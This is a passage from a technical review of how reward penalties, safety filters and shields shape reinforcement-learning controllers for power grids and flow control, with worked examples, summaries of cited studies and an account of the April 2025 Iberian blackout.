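| Quadratic | +0.0075 | 0.0025 at each node |

Raising the weight on any of these penalties changes nothing, because the regulator has no better setting. A second device, such as a battery at the far end, could bring the two voltages closer together and remove the violation. The battery's charge and wear would then need monitoring too.

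### The Bode sensitivity integral

In linear feedback loops, a theorem limits how much a controller can reduce disturbances without amplifying others. The loop's *sensitivity* |S| at a frequency ω is the size of a disturbance with the controller running, divided by its size without the controller. A value of 0.1 means that the controller removes 90% of the disturbance, and a value of 1.5 means that it makes the disturbance half as large again. If L is the combined response of the controller and the system it controls, then S = 1/(1 + L), and the *Bode sensitivity integral* is

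∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π Σ Re(pₖ).

The sum covers the unstable poles pₖ of L, which correspond to motions that would grow without feedback. The logarithm is negative where the controller reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. If L has no unstable poles, the right side is zero, so the two areas have to cancel. Unstable poles make the right side positive, so the area of amplification has to be larger than the area of reduction.

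The theorem requires that the loop be linear with properties that do not change over time, that it be stable once the controller is connected, and that L fall off at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies. A loop with L = k/s fails the last condition because it falls off only as 1/ω, and it can reduce disturbances at every frequency. Real sensors and actuators add delays and lags, which usually rule out this ideal case.

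For example, let L = k/(s(s + 1)), which has no unstable poles and meets all three conditions for any positive gain k. A higher gain makes the controller respond more strongly to errors.

| Gain k | Share of a slow disturbance left, at 0.1 rad/s | Frequencies amplified | Worst amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Above 0.71 rad/s | 1.47 times |
| 4 | 2.5% | Above 1.41 rad/s | 2.28 times |

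The higher gain removes most of what was left of the slow disturbance, but fast disturbances near 2 rad/s more than double. Whether this helps overall depends on which disturbances occur. If few are fast, the added amplification may do little harm, because the theorem fixes the area under a logarithm, not the total damage.

The integral shows that moving the damage can be unavoidable in one well-understood class of controllers. It does not apply directly to a neural-network policy, which is generally nonlinear, so it does not prove that every penalty on a learned policy must cause damage elsewhere.

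### Voltage shapes and ways of combining terms

The voltage penalties that Wang and colleagues compared in 2021 traded voltage safety against losses from reactive power, both of which the designer could see. More recent work compares ways of combining a penalty with the rest of the reward. *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design for Learning the Optimal Power* (Wolgast, 2025) studies policies that solve the *optimal power flow* problem, which means finding the lowest-cost settings that keep a network within its limits. Some designers add the penalty P to the cost J, so the reward is −J − P. Others replace the cost with the penalty when the network breaks its limits, so an invalid state earns −P, and a valid state earns −J plus a bonus large enough to place it above any invalid state.

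Suppose a policy can choose among three settings, and the bonus for a valid state is 20.

| Setting | Cost J | Penalty P | Reward if P is added | Reward if P replaces J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 3 | −9 | −3 |
| C | 9 | 2 | −11 | −2 |

If the penalty is added to the cost, the policy chooses B, which breaks a limit to save money. If the penalty replaces the cost in invalid states, the policy chooses A. When a fault makes A unavailable, the first policy still chooses B, while the second chooses C, which costs 3 more than B and lowers the penalty by 1. The second policy would still choose C if it cost 300 more, because cost doesn't affect its choice between invalid states.

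Wolgast treated these two rewards as the ends of a range and used an optimisation program to search between them. The program also varied the penalty weight, the training data and the measurements the policy received. It tried 100 designs on each of five power-flow problems and trained three policies per design. Each policy was scored on how often it found a valid solution compared with a conventional solver, and on how far the cost of its valid solutions exceeded the optimum.

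Across all five problems, a high penalty weight improved compliance with the limits and worsened the cost. Designers would expect this trade-off, but the cost score may exaggerate it because it covers only valid solutions. Suppose a lightly penalised policy finds valid solutions only in easy cases and misses the optimum by 1 on average. A heavily penalised policy does equally well in those cases and also solves an equal number of hard ones, where it misses by 3 on average. Its overall average error is 2, twice that of the lightly penalised policy, although it is no worse in the cases that both solve.

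The penalty weight did not always determine how often policies broke limits. In a load-shedding problem, where the operator pays some customers to reduce demand, Wolgast trained policies on an earlier hand-made design with penalty weights from 0.1 to 0.9. All of them broke limits too often, and the weight made little difference. Policies trained on the best automated designs found valid solutions 7% more often than the conventional solver. Those designs also used a high weight, but Wolgast attributes the difference from the hand-made design to their training data, which contained more randomly generated grid states and fewer realistic ones. The policies trained on the hand-made design had probably seen too few difficult states to learn to handle them.

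In the voltage-control problem, the automated designs had lower losses and better compliance than the hand-made one. So some of the apparent physical trade-off comes from poor training, and a better-trained policy can improve both until it reaches the Pareto front. The training algorithm matters too. When Wolgast changed only the algorithm in an automated design for dispatching generators, keeping the same reward and weights, the new policies met the limits almost perfectly but had the highest costs of the four combinations tested.

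In another problem in the set, the objective is to use as much renewable power as possible without overloading lines or transformers or breaking voltage limits. The policy can also operate three storage systems, but the objective doesn't account for their use. Each episode lasts one step, so an empty or full battery has no later consequences either. A stronger penalty on overloads could therefore lead the policy to use the batteries much more without worsening the compliance score or the cost score.

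### Penalties on switching a transmission grid

Operators can relieve an overloaded line by changing how lines connect inside substations, but each change wears the switches and may leave the grid less able to survive a fault. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a series of policies with three rewards: one for spare capacity on the lines, one for staying close to the normal layout, and one for switching infrequently. They weighted the rewards differently for each policy so that an operator could choose among the policies.

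The tests used a simulated grid with five substations and episodes of up to a week. When an adversary disconnected lines, policies trained on several rewards were 30% more successful at preventing grid failure than the usual policy trained on one reward. The additional rewards therefore don't seem to have moved the damage into more grid failures. A plausible reason is that grids tend to be more secure close to their normal, fully connected layout, so a penalty for moving away from that layout also protects against the loss of a line.

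This evidence is limited because the grid is tiny and only two weekly scenarios were set aside for testing. The researchers also selected the best of several multi-reward policies by how long each kept the grid running, so part of the advantage may come from having more policies to choose from.

The formulas could let damage move in ways that a total score would hide. The switching reward counts the actions so far in a fixed interval, such as an hour or a day, and applies its penalty at every remaining step of that interval. With five-minute steps and a one-day interval, an action in the first step lowers the reward 288 times, while one in the last step lowers it once. A policy can therefore get more reward by delaying switches until just before the count resets, even if the equipment wears just as much and the delay leaves a line heavily loaded for longer.

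The line-loading reward adds up the squares of the lines' spare capacities, counting an overloaded line as zero. Suppose two lines with limits of 100 amps carry 120 amps between them. If each carries 60, their spare capacities are 40 and 40, and the sum of squares is 3,200. If one carries all 120 and the other none, the sum is 10,000, although one line is overloaded. If the software follows the published formula, the policy can therefore earn more at a given step by concentrating power on one line. The overload may eventually end the episode, which gives the policy a separate reason to avoid it.

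### Small changes in weight and different behaviour

Slightly raising a weight in the reward can lead a controller to a different strategy. *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (Jagtap, 2026) reviews controllers that use jets of air or moving surfaces to change how air flows around an object. According to the review, modest changes in the weights on drag, energy use or swirling motion can produce "qualitatively different actuation". It cites an early study of the flow behind a cylinder for this claim and adds no new experiment.

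An example with two strategies shows the mechanism. Suppose strong pulses of air reduce drag by 10 units and use 4 units of energy, while weak steady jets reduce it by 8 and use 1. With a weight w on energy, the rewards are 10 − 4w and 8 − w, so the pulses earn the higher reward only when w is below two-thirds. Raising the weight from 0.66 to 0.67 therefore switches the best strategy from pulses to steady jets, even though the two rewards are almost equal at those weights.

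Effects that the reward doesn't measure can change abruptly at the same time. If the pulses shake the structure and the steady jets reduce lift, the small change in penalty weight replaces one problem with the other. A designer who watched only the total reward would see almost no difference.

Researchers can check whether a controller improves one quantity at the expense of another by training it with and without a penalty on the quantity most likely to suffer. *Hypersonic Flow Control* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) describes an earlier study that did this for a simulated aircraft wing section, with a penalty on losing lift. Drag fell in both cases, so the controller did not need complete freedom to sacrifice lift.

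Simulator errors can also make a penalty look more effective than it is. Jagtap warns that some flow simulators damp fluctuations too strongly, which makes the jets appear to have more control than they would in reality. A penalty on fluctuations could then seem to remove them with almost no trade-off, but they would return in a wind tunnel.

### When ending the episode is the best option

A penalty that moves damage does the most harm when the whole system fails as a result. Many simulations end when the system fails. In the Grid2Op simulator, for example, an episode ends if the grid blacks out or any customer's demand goes unmet (Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero, 2025, *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*). The policy then receives no more rewards, and therefore no more penalties.

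If every step brings a penalty, failing early can raise the return. Let c be the penalty at each step, T the number of steps left and F the one-time penalty for failure. Continuing is better only if

F > c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

For a day of five-minute steps, T is 288. With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, continuing loses about 94 points, so a failure penalty of 200 is large enough. If the designer triples the weight on voltage violations to protect customers better but leaves the failure penalty at 200, continuing loses about 283 points. A policy that can't reduce the violations then scores higher by causing a blackout.

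A policy can learn to fail early even if the best policy would keep the system running. In a 100-step episode with the same failure penalty of 200 and no discounting, a well-trained controller might lose 1 point per step, or 100 in total. An untrained one might lose 10 per step, for a total of 1,000 if it survives but only 250, including the penalty, if it fails after five steps. Because the shorter episodes score better, training makes the actions that led to failure more likely. The policy then spends less and less time in the later steps, where it could have learned to avoid the violations.

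Designers can raise the failure penalty or add a fixed bonus for every step survived. The bonus would not change which policy is best if every episode had the same length, but when failure ends the episode, the policy loses all the remaining bonuses. Hu and colleagues used both remedies on their simulated grid.

One-step episodes, like those Wolgast used, also remove the problem, because there are no later penalties to escape. They work well for a controller that solves each moment separately but poorly for one that manages stored energy, because training leaves out an action's effects on later steps.

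The same incentive can arise without any explicit reward for failure. In Lautenbacher and colleagues' study, the reward for staying close to the normal layout is positive in that layout and negative outside it. Suppose those values are +1 and −1 and a policy trains on this reward alone. If the normal layout would fail after 200 steps and a changed layout would last the full week of 2,016 steps, letting the grid fail scores 200. Switching just before the failure and surviving the week scores about −1,600. The line-loading reward counteracts this if its weight is large enough, because it is never negative and keeps accumulating while the grid survives. Lautenbacher and colleagues also judged their finished policies by how long the grid lasted, which a policy could not improve by failing early.

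### The Iberian blackout

Human operators faced a similar trade-off before the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, which involved no learned controller. They acted to calm oscillations, which raised the voltage. Those actions played a limited part in what followed, according to *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a set of slides from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, that summarises the expert panel's March 2026 report.

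POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an article in an industry magazine, gives the sequence of events.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Oscillation at 0.63 Hz, driven by power-electronic equipment, mainly in Spain and Portugal |
| 12:19–12:22 | Oscillation at 0.2 Hz, in which large areas of Europe's grid swing against one another |
| By 12:32 | Oscillations have subsided and voltages have settled below 420 kV |
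| From 12:32:00 | Voltages rise at many nodes |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16–12:33:18 | Another 1,655 MW of generation disconnects |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

French and Spanish operators followed a shared procedure against the oscillations, reducing exports from Spain and reconnecting lines inside the country. They also switched the direct-current link between the two countries to a fixed power flow, according to an earlier ENTSO-E account reported by S&P Global.

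These measures damped the oscillations but also left the transmission lines carrying less power. A line's capacitance produces reactive power, the part of the flow that moves back and forth between the network's electric and magnetic fields and strongly affects voltage. The line also consumes reactive power in proportion to the square of its current, so halving the current cuts that consumption to a quarter. A lightly loaded line therefore produces more reactive power than it consumes, which raises the voltage around it.

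According to ENTSO-E's slides, these measures naturally raised the voltage, but it stayed within the operating range. The rapid rise began about ten minutes after the second oscillation ended. According to POWER, about 500 MW of large renewable generation reduced its output at that point. Those plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less as the voltage was rising. Each power station that then disconnected also stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further.

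The voltage also fell during the oscillations, so operators had to disconnect some shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power and lower the voltage. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. Spanish operators switch the reactors by hand, and they did not have time to connect the rest.

The panel therefore did not conclude that damping the oscillations caused the blackout. ENTSO-E's web page on the investigation, *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), lists oscillations among many interacting factors, along with gaps in voltage control and the disconnection of generators. The UK Energy Research Centre's commentary, *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, quotes the final report's finding that "the key phenomenon in the incident was the non-effectiveness of voltage control".

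The operators could see the voltage rise that followed their measures, but a reward with a typical voltage penalty might not have penalized it. At 12:32 the oscillations were gone and every recorded limit was apparently met, so a penalty that starts above 420 kV (1.05 per unit on a 400 kV network) would have been zero. The reward would have needed a term for voltage margin, or for the reactive power that the grid could still absorb at short notice, to reflect how much less room the grid had for another disturbance.

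## How policies behave under hard constraints

A hard limit of 420 kV would not have taken effect in Spain at 12:32 either. When a hard limit does take effect, it changes how the policy behaves. The policy may operate right at the limit, stay further from it than necessary, switch rapidly near it, come to depend on the filter's corrections, or reach a state where no safe action is left.

### Operating at the limit

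If a constraint rules out the action that would otherwise be best, the best permitted action usually lies on the edge of the permitted set. In the two-source example, a 3 MW limit on the battery leads the policy to run it at exactly 3 MW. Operating at the limit leaves no margin for an error in the model or a disturbance that the filter did not allow for.

Projection always moves an unsafe action to the edge of the safe set, so the executed action is at the limit at least as often as the filter makes a correction. Markgraf and colleagues counted corrections in a simulated navigation task where obstacles block the shortest route to the goal. For policies trained with TD3, which choose one definite action in each state, the filter corrected about 84 actions per episode. Some other policies averaged exactly 100 corrections with no variation, which suggests that an episode has 100 steps and that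 most of the TD3 policies' actions were at the limit.

### Action aliasing

Projection also causes action aliasing. If u_b is a point on the edge of a convex safe set and the direction n points straight out of the set there, the filter turns every proposal u_b + ζn with ζ > 0 into u_b, so the training algorithm can't distinguish these proposals.

Under the 3 MW limit, aliasing does no harm as long as 3 MW is the best battery output. But demand might drop to 2 MW while a half-trained policy still proposes 10 MW from the battery and nothing from the generator. The filter then executes 3 MW, which is 1 MW too much, and the reward is −1. A proposal of 2 MW would earn 0, but proposals of 9 or 11 MW also earn −1, so the training algorithm can't learn from small changes that a lower proposal would be better. It can learn this only if a random trial falls below 3 MW.

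The filter discards more information when the policy's proposed outputs exceed two limits at once. If the battery is limited to 3 MW and the generator to 8 MW, and the policy proposes 10 MW from the battery and 12 MW from the generator, the filter returns 3 MW and 8 MW. Small changes to either proposed output don't change what the filter returns.

### Filter in the environment or in the policy

Designers can treat the filter as part of the environment or as the last layer of the policy. Markgraf and colleagues worked out where each arrangement loses the training signal. The algorithms they studied train two neural networks: the policy, and a *critic* that estimates future reward. For a policy that chooses definite actions, training follows the gradient

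∇J = E[∇π(x) · ∇q(x, u)].

Here ∇π measures how the policy's proposal changes with its parameters, and ∇q measures how the critic's estimate q changes with the action u.

When the filter is part of the environment, the critic learns from the policy's original proposals. All proposals beyond the edge receive the same reward in the data, so an accurate critic is flat there and ∇q has no outward component.

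With the filter in the policy, the critic evaluates only safe actions and isn't flat. The policy's gradient still loses information, because the chain rule multiplies it by the derivative of the projection. That derivative is zero in the outward direction, since moving an unsafe proposal further out doesn't change its projection. In the example, raising a 10 MW battery proposal by 1 MW doesn't change the battery's executed power, while raising an acceptable generator proposal by 1 MW raises the generator's executed power by 1 MW.

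Markgraf and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable return is the same in both arrangements. They expected training to go worse with the filter inside the policy, because the projection's derivative is always zero in the outward direction. With the filter outside the policy, only a perfect critic would be completely flat in that direction, and a real critic's errors may leave a slope that training can follow. For some algorithms with random policies, including advantage actor-critic (A2C), the two arrangements produce identical updates.

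They tested this on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor drone, the navigation task, and managing energy in a building. The building has solar panels, and the policy controls its battery and heat pump. The reward subtracts the electricity bill and the squared difference between the indoor temperature and its target. The filter keeps the room between 18 and 24°C and the battery within its capacity.

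The table gives mean results for TD3 over seven training runs. All the remedies have a weight of 1.

| Arrangement | Building: corrections per episode | Building: return | Quadrotor: corrections per episode | Quadrotor: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in environment | 17.2 | −16.1 | 194 | −49.4 |
| Same, with a penalty on corrections | 0 | −23.1 | 66 | −43.3 |
| Filter in policy | 23.0 | −26.5 | 200 | −66.3 |
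| Same, with a loss on each correction | 15.8 | −13.6 | 182 | −50.0 |
| Same, with a critic for future corrections | 11.1 | −14.4 | 142 | −54.2 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the environment worked better than putting it in the policy on three of the four tasks. The exception was the pendulum, where the difference was small. Several runs with the filter in the policy never converged. That arrangement also took 3 to 12 times as long to compute, because training has to differentiate through an optimisation problem at every step.

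### Penalising the correction

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

w‖u − Φ(u)‖²,

where Φ(u) is the action that the filter executes. Under the 3 MW limit, a proposal of 10 MW incurs a penalty of 49w and one of 9 MW incurs 36w, so the training algorithm again has a reason to lower the proposal.

When the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward can't fix the zero derivative. Designers can instead add the squared correction to the training loss, which pulls proposed actions back as far as the edge of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues proposed a second critic that predicts future corrections and can also move proposed actions into the set's interior. On every task with TD3, at least one of these two remedies matched or outperformed a filter placed in the environment with a penalty.

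On the quadrotor, the ordinary penalty cut corrections by two-thirds and improved the return. In the building, it eliminated corrections, but the average return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. The policy was too cautious, giving up reward to stay away from limits that the filter was already enforcing. With a penalty weight of 0.1, there were 3.1 corrections per episode and the return was −18.7. The standard deviations between runs were about 9 to 12 points, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

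The limits did not require this caution. When Markgraf and colleagues used A2C on the same building, a penalty with a weight of 2 reduced corrections from 17.5 to 2.2 and slightly improved the return, from −14.1 to −13.4. In theory, a policy can avoid the penalty by proposing exactly what the filter would have executed, so the penalty does not lower the best achievable return. But training adds random noise to the actions, so a policy that operates exactly at a limit will often propose actions beyond it and incur the penalty. This probably explains why some policies learn to keep a margin.

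The remedy brings back the problem of choosing a penalty weight. On the pendulum with A2C, the average return was −177 without a penalty, −25 with a weight of 0.5 and −114 with a weight of 1. In the navigation task, a weight of 1 raised A2C's corrections from 57 to 100 per episode and lowered its return from −19 to −50. Markgraf and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of balancing the task against safety when the best route runs close to the obstacles. A badly chosen weight harms only performance, because the filter still blocks unsafe actions.

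The designer can also record the correction as a cost separate from the reward, as *SafeOR-Gym* does in two industrial scheduling tasks. A constrained algorithm can then learn the cost's weight during training, but the designer still has to set a limit on the cost.

The building experiment does not show what happened to quantities outside the constraints. The return includes both the bill and the deviation from the target temperature, so its fall could reflect a higher bill, a less comfortable room or both. Battery wear is in neither the reward nor the constraints, and the results do not include it.

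### Training with and without the filter

A designer could avoid aliasing by training the policy without a filter and adding one afterwards. But the policy then cannot adapt to the filter's corrections, which is why the two-source policy left 7 MW of demand unserved.

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) compared the two approaches in simulation and on a Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor drone. They found that policies performed better when trained with the filter, because they could learn to account for it. They also tested several ways of including the filter in training. According to Markgraf and colleagues, the hardware tests confirmed an earlier finding that a penalty proportional to the filter's correction often gives better policies than a constant penalty or none.

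*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) makes the stronger claim that training under a sufficiently permissive filter does not reduce the policy's eventual performance. Experiments on two tasks, Circle and Goal, support the theorem. Policies trained under a filter did as well as unconstrained ones, and sometimes better. They also trained faster, particularly on Circle, because the filter removed unsafe exploration. On Goal, constrained policy optimization, which limits only the expected total cost, earned a substantially lower return with the same amount of training.

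This does not contradict the loss in the building, because the theorem covers a policy's performance after enough training, and the building policies also had a penalty in their reward. The condition that the filter be permissive is important for grids, because a filter designed to always leave room for a sudden 2 MW jump in demand will block actions that would have been safe on most days. The policy then performs worse than an unfiltered one, however well it trains.

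A policy trained under a filter can also become dependent on it. An unsafe proposal earns the same reward as its correction, so without a penalty, training doesn't favor safe proposals. The quadrotor policy in the table needed about 194 corrections in an episode that apparently lasted 200 steps, so if its filter failed, almost every action would be one the filter would have corrected as unsafe. Raising the penalty weight to 2 reduced the corrections to 46, still too many for the policy to fly safely without the filter.

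### Rapid switching at the boundary

A shield that accepts or rejects whole actions can cause rapid switching. Suppose the battery in the two-source example has reached its 1 MWh floor, and a solar panel charges it at 1 MW whenever it isn't discharging. At every five-minute step, the policy proposes discharging at 3 MW, which would use 0.25 MWh. The shield rejects this for three steps while the battery gains 0.25 MWh, then accepts it on the fourth, which brings the charge back to the floor. The cycle repeats every 20 minutes, and each time the generator has to reduce its output by nearly 3 MW and raise it again.

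A control barrier function avoids much of this because the permitted discharge rises gradually with the charge. Under the condition b ≤ 3(E − 1), a battery that has recovered to 1.08 MWh may deliver only about 0.25 MW.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues examined this behaviour, which control engineers call *chattering*, on their drone. The power-grid studies discussed here report no comparable measurement. Their counts of corrections do not show how often the executed action reversed, and a policy that the filter corrects in the same way at every step may not chatter at all.

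### A one-step shield on a transmission grid

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* tested a shield in the Grid2Op simulator. A learned policy proposes a change to the network, and the shield simulates one step ahead and rejects the change if any line would exceed 98% of its loading limit. According to the appendix, the policy could only disconnect a single line or do nothing, and the shield replaced every rejected action with doing nothing.

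The table compares plain policies with *hierarchical* ones, in which the learned part chooses only a broad change to the network and a separate layer carries it out. Peak loading is the highest loading on any line during an episode, averaged over episodes of up to 200 steps.

| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, normal | Plain policy | 164 | 0.92 | No shield |
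| Small grid, normal | Plain policy with shield | 188 | 0.89 | Not given |
| Small grid, normal | Random actions with shield | 102 | 0.96 | Not given |
| Small grid, forced line outage | Plain policy | 50 | 1.21 | No shield |
| Small grid, forced line outage | Plain policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Small grid, forced line outage | Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Plain policy | 200 | 0.88 | No shield |
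| Large grid | Shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Large grid | Hierarchical policy without shield | 200 | 0.98 | No shield |
| Large grid | Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

On the small grid, random actions with a shield led to the highest line loading of the three controllers and the shortest survival. They also earned about 6 points per step, compared with 11 for the plain policy and 13 for the plain policy with a shield. The study describes this shield-only baseline as overly conservative, but the high loading doesn't suggest much caution, since a cautious controller should keep lines lightly loaded. The simplest explanation for the poor results is that a shield only rejects bad actions and doesn't help the controller find good ones.

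A shield can fail when it has no safe action to substitute, as the forced-outage test shows. The shield rejected about 24 proposed actions per episode, but line loading still peaked at an average of 1.14 times the limit. It substituted doing nothing without checking whether that was safe, and doing nothing does not relieve a line that is already overloaded. The hierarchical policy kept the average peak at 0.85 times the limit in the same test, so the outages alone did not make overloads unavoidable. The plain policy probably took actions that passed the one-step check but led to states where doing nothing could not keep the grid safe. The shield did not require that a safe action remain available after each step, and the safety guarantee depends on that condition.

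On the large grid, every controller survived all 200 steps, including the plain policy with no shield, so the test provides no evidence that the shield improved survival. The combination of hierarchy and shield did have the lowest loading, by a narrow margin. The policies had trained only on the small grid but ran the larger one for 200 steps without retraining.

The study reports only quantities that the shield protected. If disconnecting lines was the only action available, each intervention removed a line from the grid and could have made it less able to survive the next fault. Counting the lines out of service, or checking the loading after the loss of each remaining line in turn, would have tested this. The study also omits voltage, cost and switch wear, so it is unknown whether any of them worsened.

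### Constrained training on RL2Grid

A policy trained to respect limits doesn't need a simulator during operation, but this approach has had poor results on grids. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) worked with RTE and other grid operators to build *RL2Grid*, a set of Grid2Op tasks. Each episode covers up to a month in five-minute steps, and a controller's survival rate is the share of the episode for which the grid keeps running.

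The benchmark defines two constraints. The first forbids leaving demand unserved or splitting the grid into disconnected parts. The second limits the total number of overloads and the line disconnections they cause. Operators would enforce the first at every moment, but the benchmark turns both into limits on an accumulated cost because common algorithms handle these more easily. The policies were therefore trained under limits that apply on average, with the first limit set to zero.

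On the 14-node grid with 50 switching actions, ordinary PPO had a survival rate of 74%. The Lagrangian version of PPO struggled to keep the grid running and often exceeded the limits it was trained to stay within. Its overloads were more severe than those of the unconstrained policies. Marchesini and colleagues suggest that the constrained policies had trouble learning the task at all.

The zero budget may have contributed to this result, because it keeps the learned multiplier from ever falling. The rewards also differed, since only the unconstrained tasks included the fixed penalty for disconnected lines. The result is therefore weak evidence against constraints in general. In PowerZooJax, a Lagrangian policy removed most overloads, though at a much higher operating cost.

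A simple rule improved survival far more than the constraints did. It lets the policy act only when at least one line reaches 95% of its limit. The rule raised PPO's survival rate from 74% to 99% and that of another algorithm, DQN, from 7% to 86%, although it does not check whether the policy's actions are safe. It also helped on the larger grids, but there no combination of rule and algorithm for switching lines had a survival rate above 29%.

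Marchesini and colleagues also tracked the lines' spare capacity and how far the network departed from its original layout, neither of which the constraints cover. Successful policies kept more spare capacity but changed the layout more. The extra changes could increase switch wear, which the benchmark does not measure. Since the constrained policies were not successful, this pattern is weak evidence of how a working constraint would affect either quantity.

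### A safety stack for frequency control

*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) measured a physical quantity that neither the reward nor the safety check covered, which the other grid studies did not do. The study used a simulated model of the grid in north-eastern North America, with 140 nodes and 48 generators. The policy is a Decision Transformer, a neural network that learns from records of past operation to predict the next action, given a target for the total reward. The records came from 12 simulated hours of a conventional PID controller with random noise added to its actions.

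Each proposal passes through two checks:

1. A linear approximation predicts the line flows, and the check also applies limits to voltages and to how fast generators change their output.
2. A simplified model predicts the grid's frequency over the next second. The check rejects the action if the frequency would fall to 59.4 Hz or change faster than 0.5 Hz per second.

If either check rejects a proposal, the PID controller acts instead. It doesn't depend on the policy, but the algorithm doesn't apply the same checks to the controller's output.

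In the main test, Shamseldein replaced the 14 largest generators with wind turbines, which reduces the grid's *inertia*, the stored motion that slows changes in frequency. The stack rejected only 0.78% of proposals. The policy reduced the accumulated *area control error*, a measure of frequency deviations and unplanned flows between regions, from 0.26 MW·s to almost zero. Shamseldein acknowledges that 0.26 was already very small. The simulator also forces supply and demand to balance at each step, which makes frequency control easier for every controller. Operating cost, which the reward includes, was about 2% higher than under PID control, a small difference compared with the variation between episodes.

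The second check treats all 48 generators as a single machine. This speeds up the calculation, but a single machine cannot represent generators in one region swinging against those in another. Shamseldein therefore measured the damping ratio of the main swing separately by linearising the system around its normal operating point.

| Grid | Damping with no control | With PID | With the learned policy | Proposals rejected |
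|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 generators replaced | 0.0140 | 0.0315 | 0.0140 | 1.6% |
| Original generators | 0.0098 | 0.0222 | 0.0098 | 99.9% |

The rejection rates come from a separate set of runs. Compared with no control, the PID controller more than doubled the damping ratio, while the learned policy left it unchanged. On the grid with 14 generators replaced, a swing takes about 1.6 seconds to shrink by half under PID control and about 3.7 seconds under the learned policy.

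This looks like neglect, since the policy did not push damping below its uncontrolled level. The operator would still lose damping by installing it, because the PID controller had been adding some that nobody had specified. The measurement is uncertain, though. Shamseldein argues that linearisation cannot capture a policy that responds to the last 3.2 seconds of history. A separate estimate from the simulated episodes also gave the learned policy less damping, 0.0019 compared with 0.0051, but Shamseldein considers that comparison uninformative because the simulator forces supply and demand to balance.

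The last column shows how heavily a policy can come to depend on its safety stack when conditions change. With the original generators, the stack rejected almost every proposal, so the PID controller was effectively running the grid. Shamseldein attributes this to training on the low-inertia grid, although inertia in the training data varied over a range that included the original value. The stack also rejected far more proposals at light load, and it rejected 95–100% of those from a separately trained version of the policy in every test of the control interval. The area control error stayed fairly low throughout, so an operator who watched only that number might not notice that the learned policy had stopped controlling the grid.

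The stack is also largely untested against the loss of a line. In 19 of 20 such tests, the power-flow calculation found no solution, which Shamseldein attributes to the grid model and the solver. All 20 tests with a lost generator worked, and the frequency stayed at 60 Hz. Shamseldein plans to extend the second check with a multi-machine model and a damping monitor, which would let the stack reject actions that leave these swings poorly damped.
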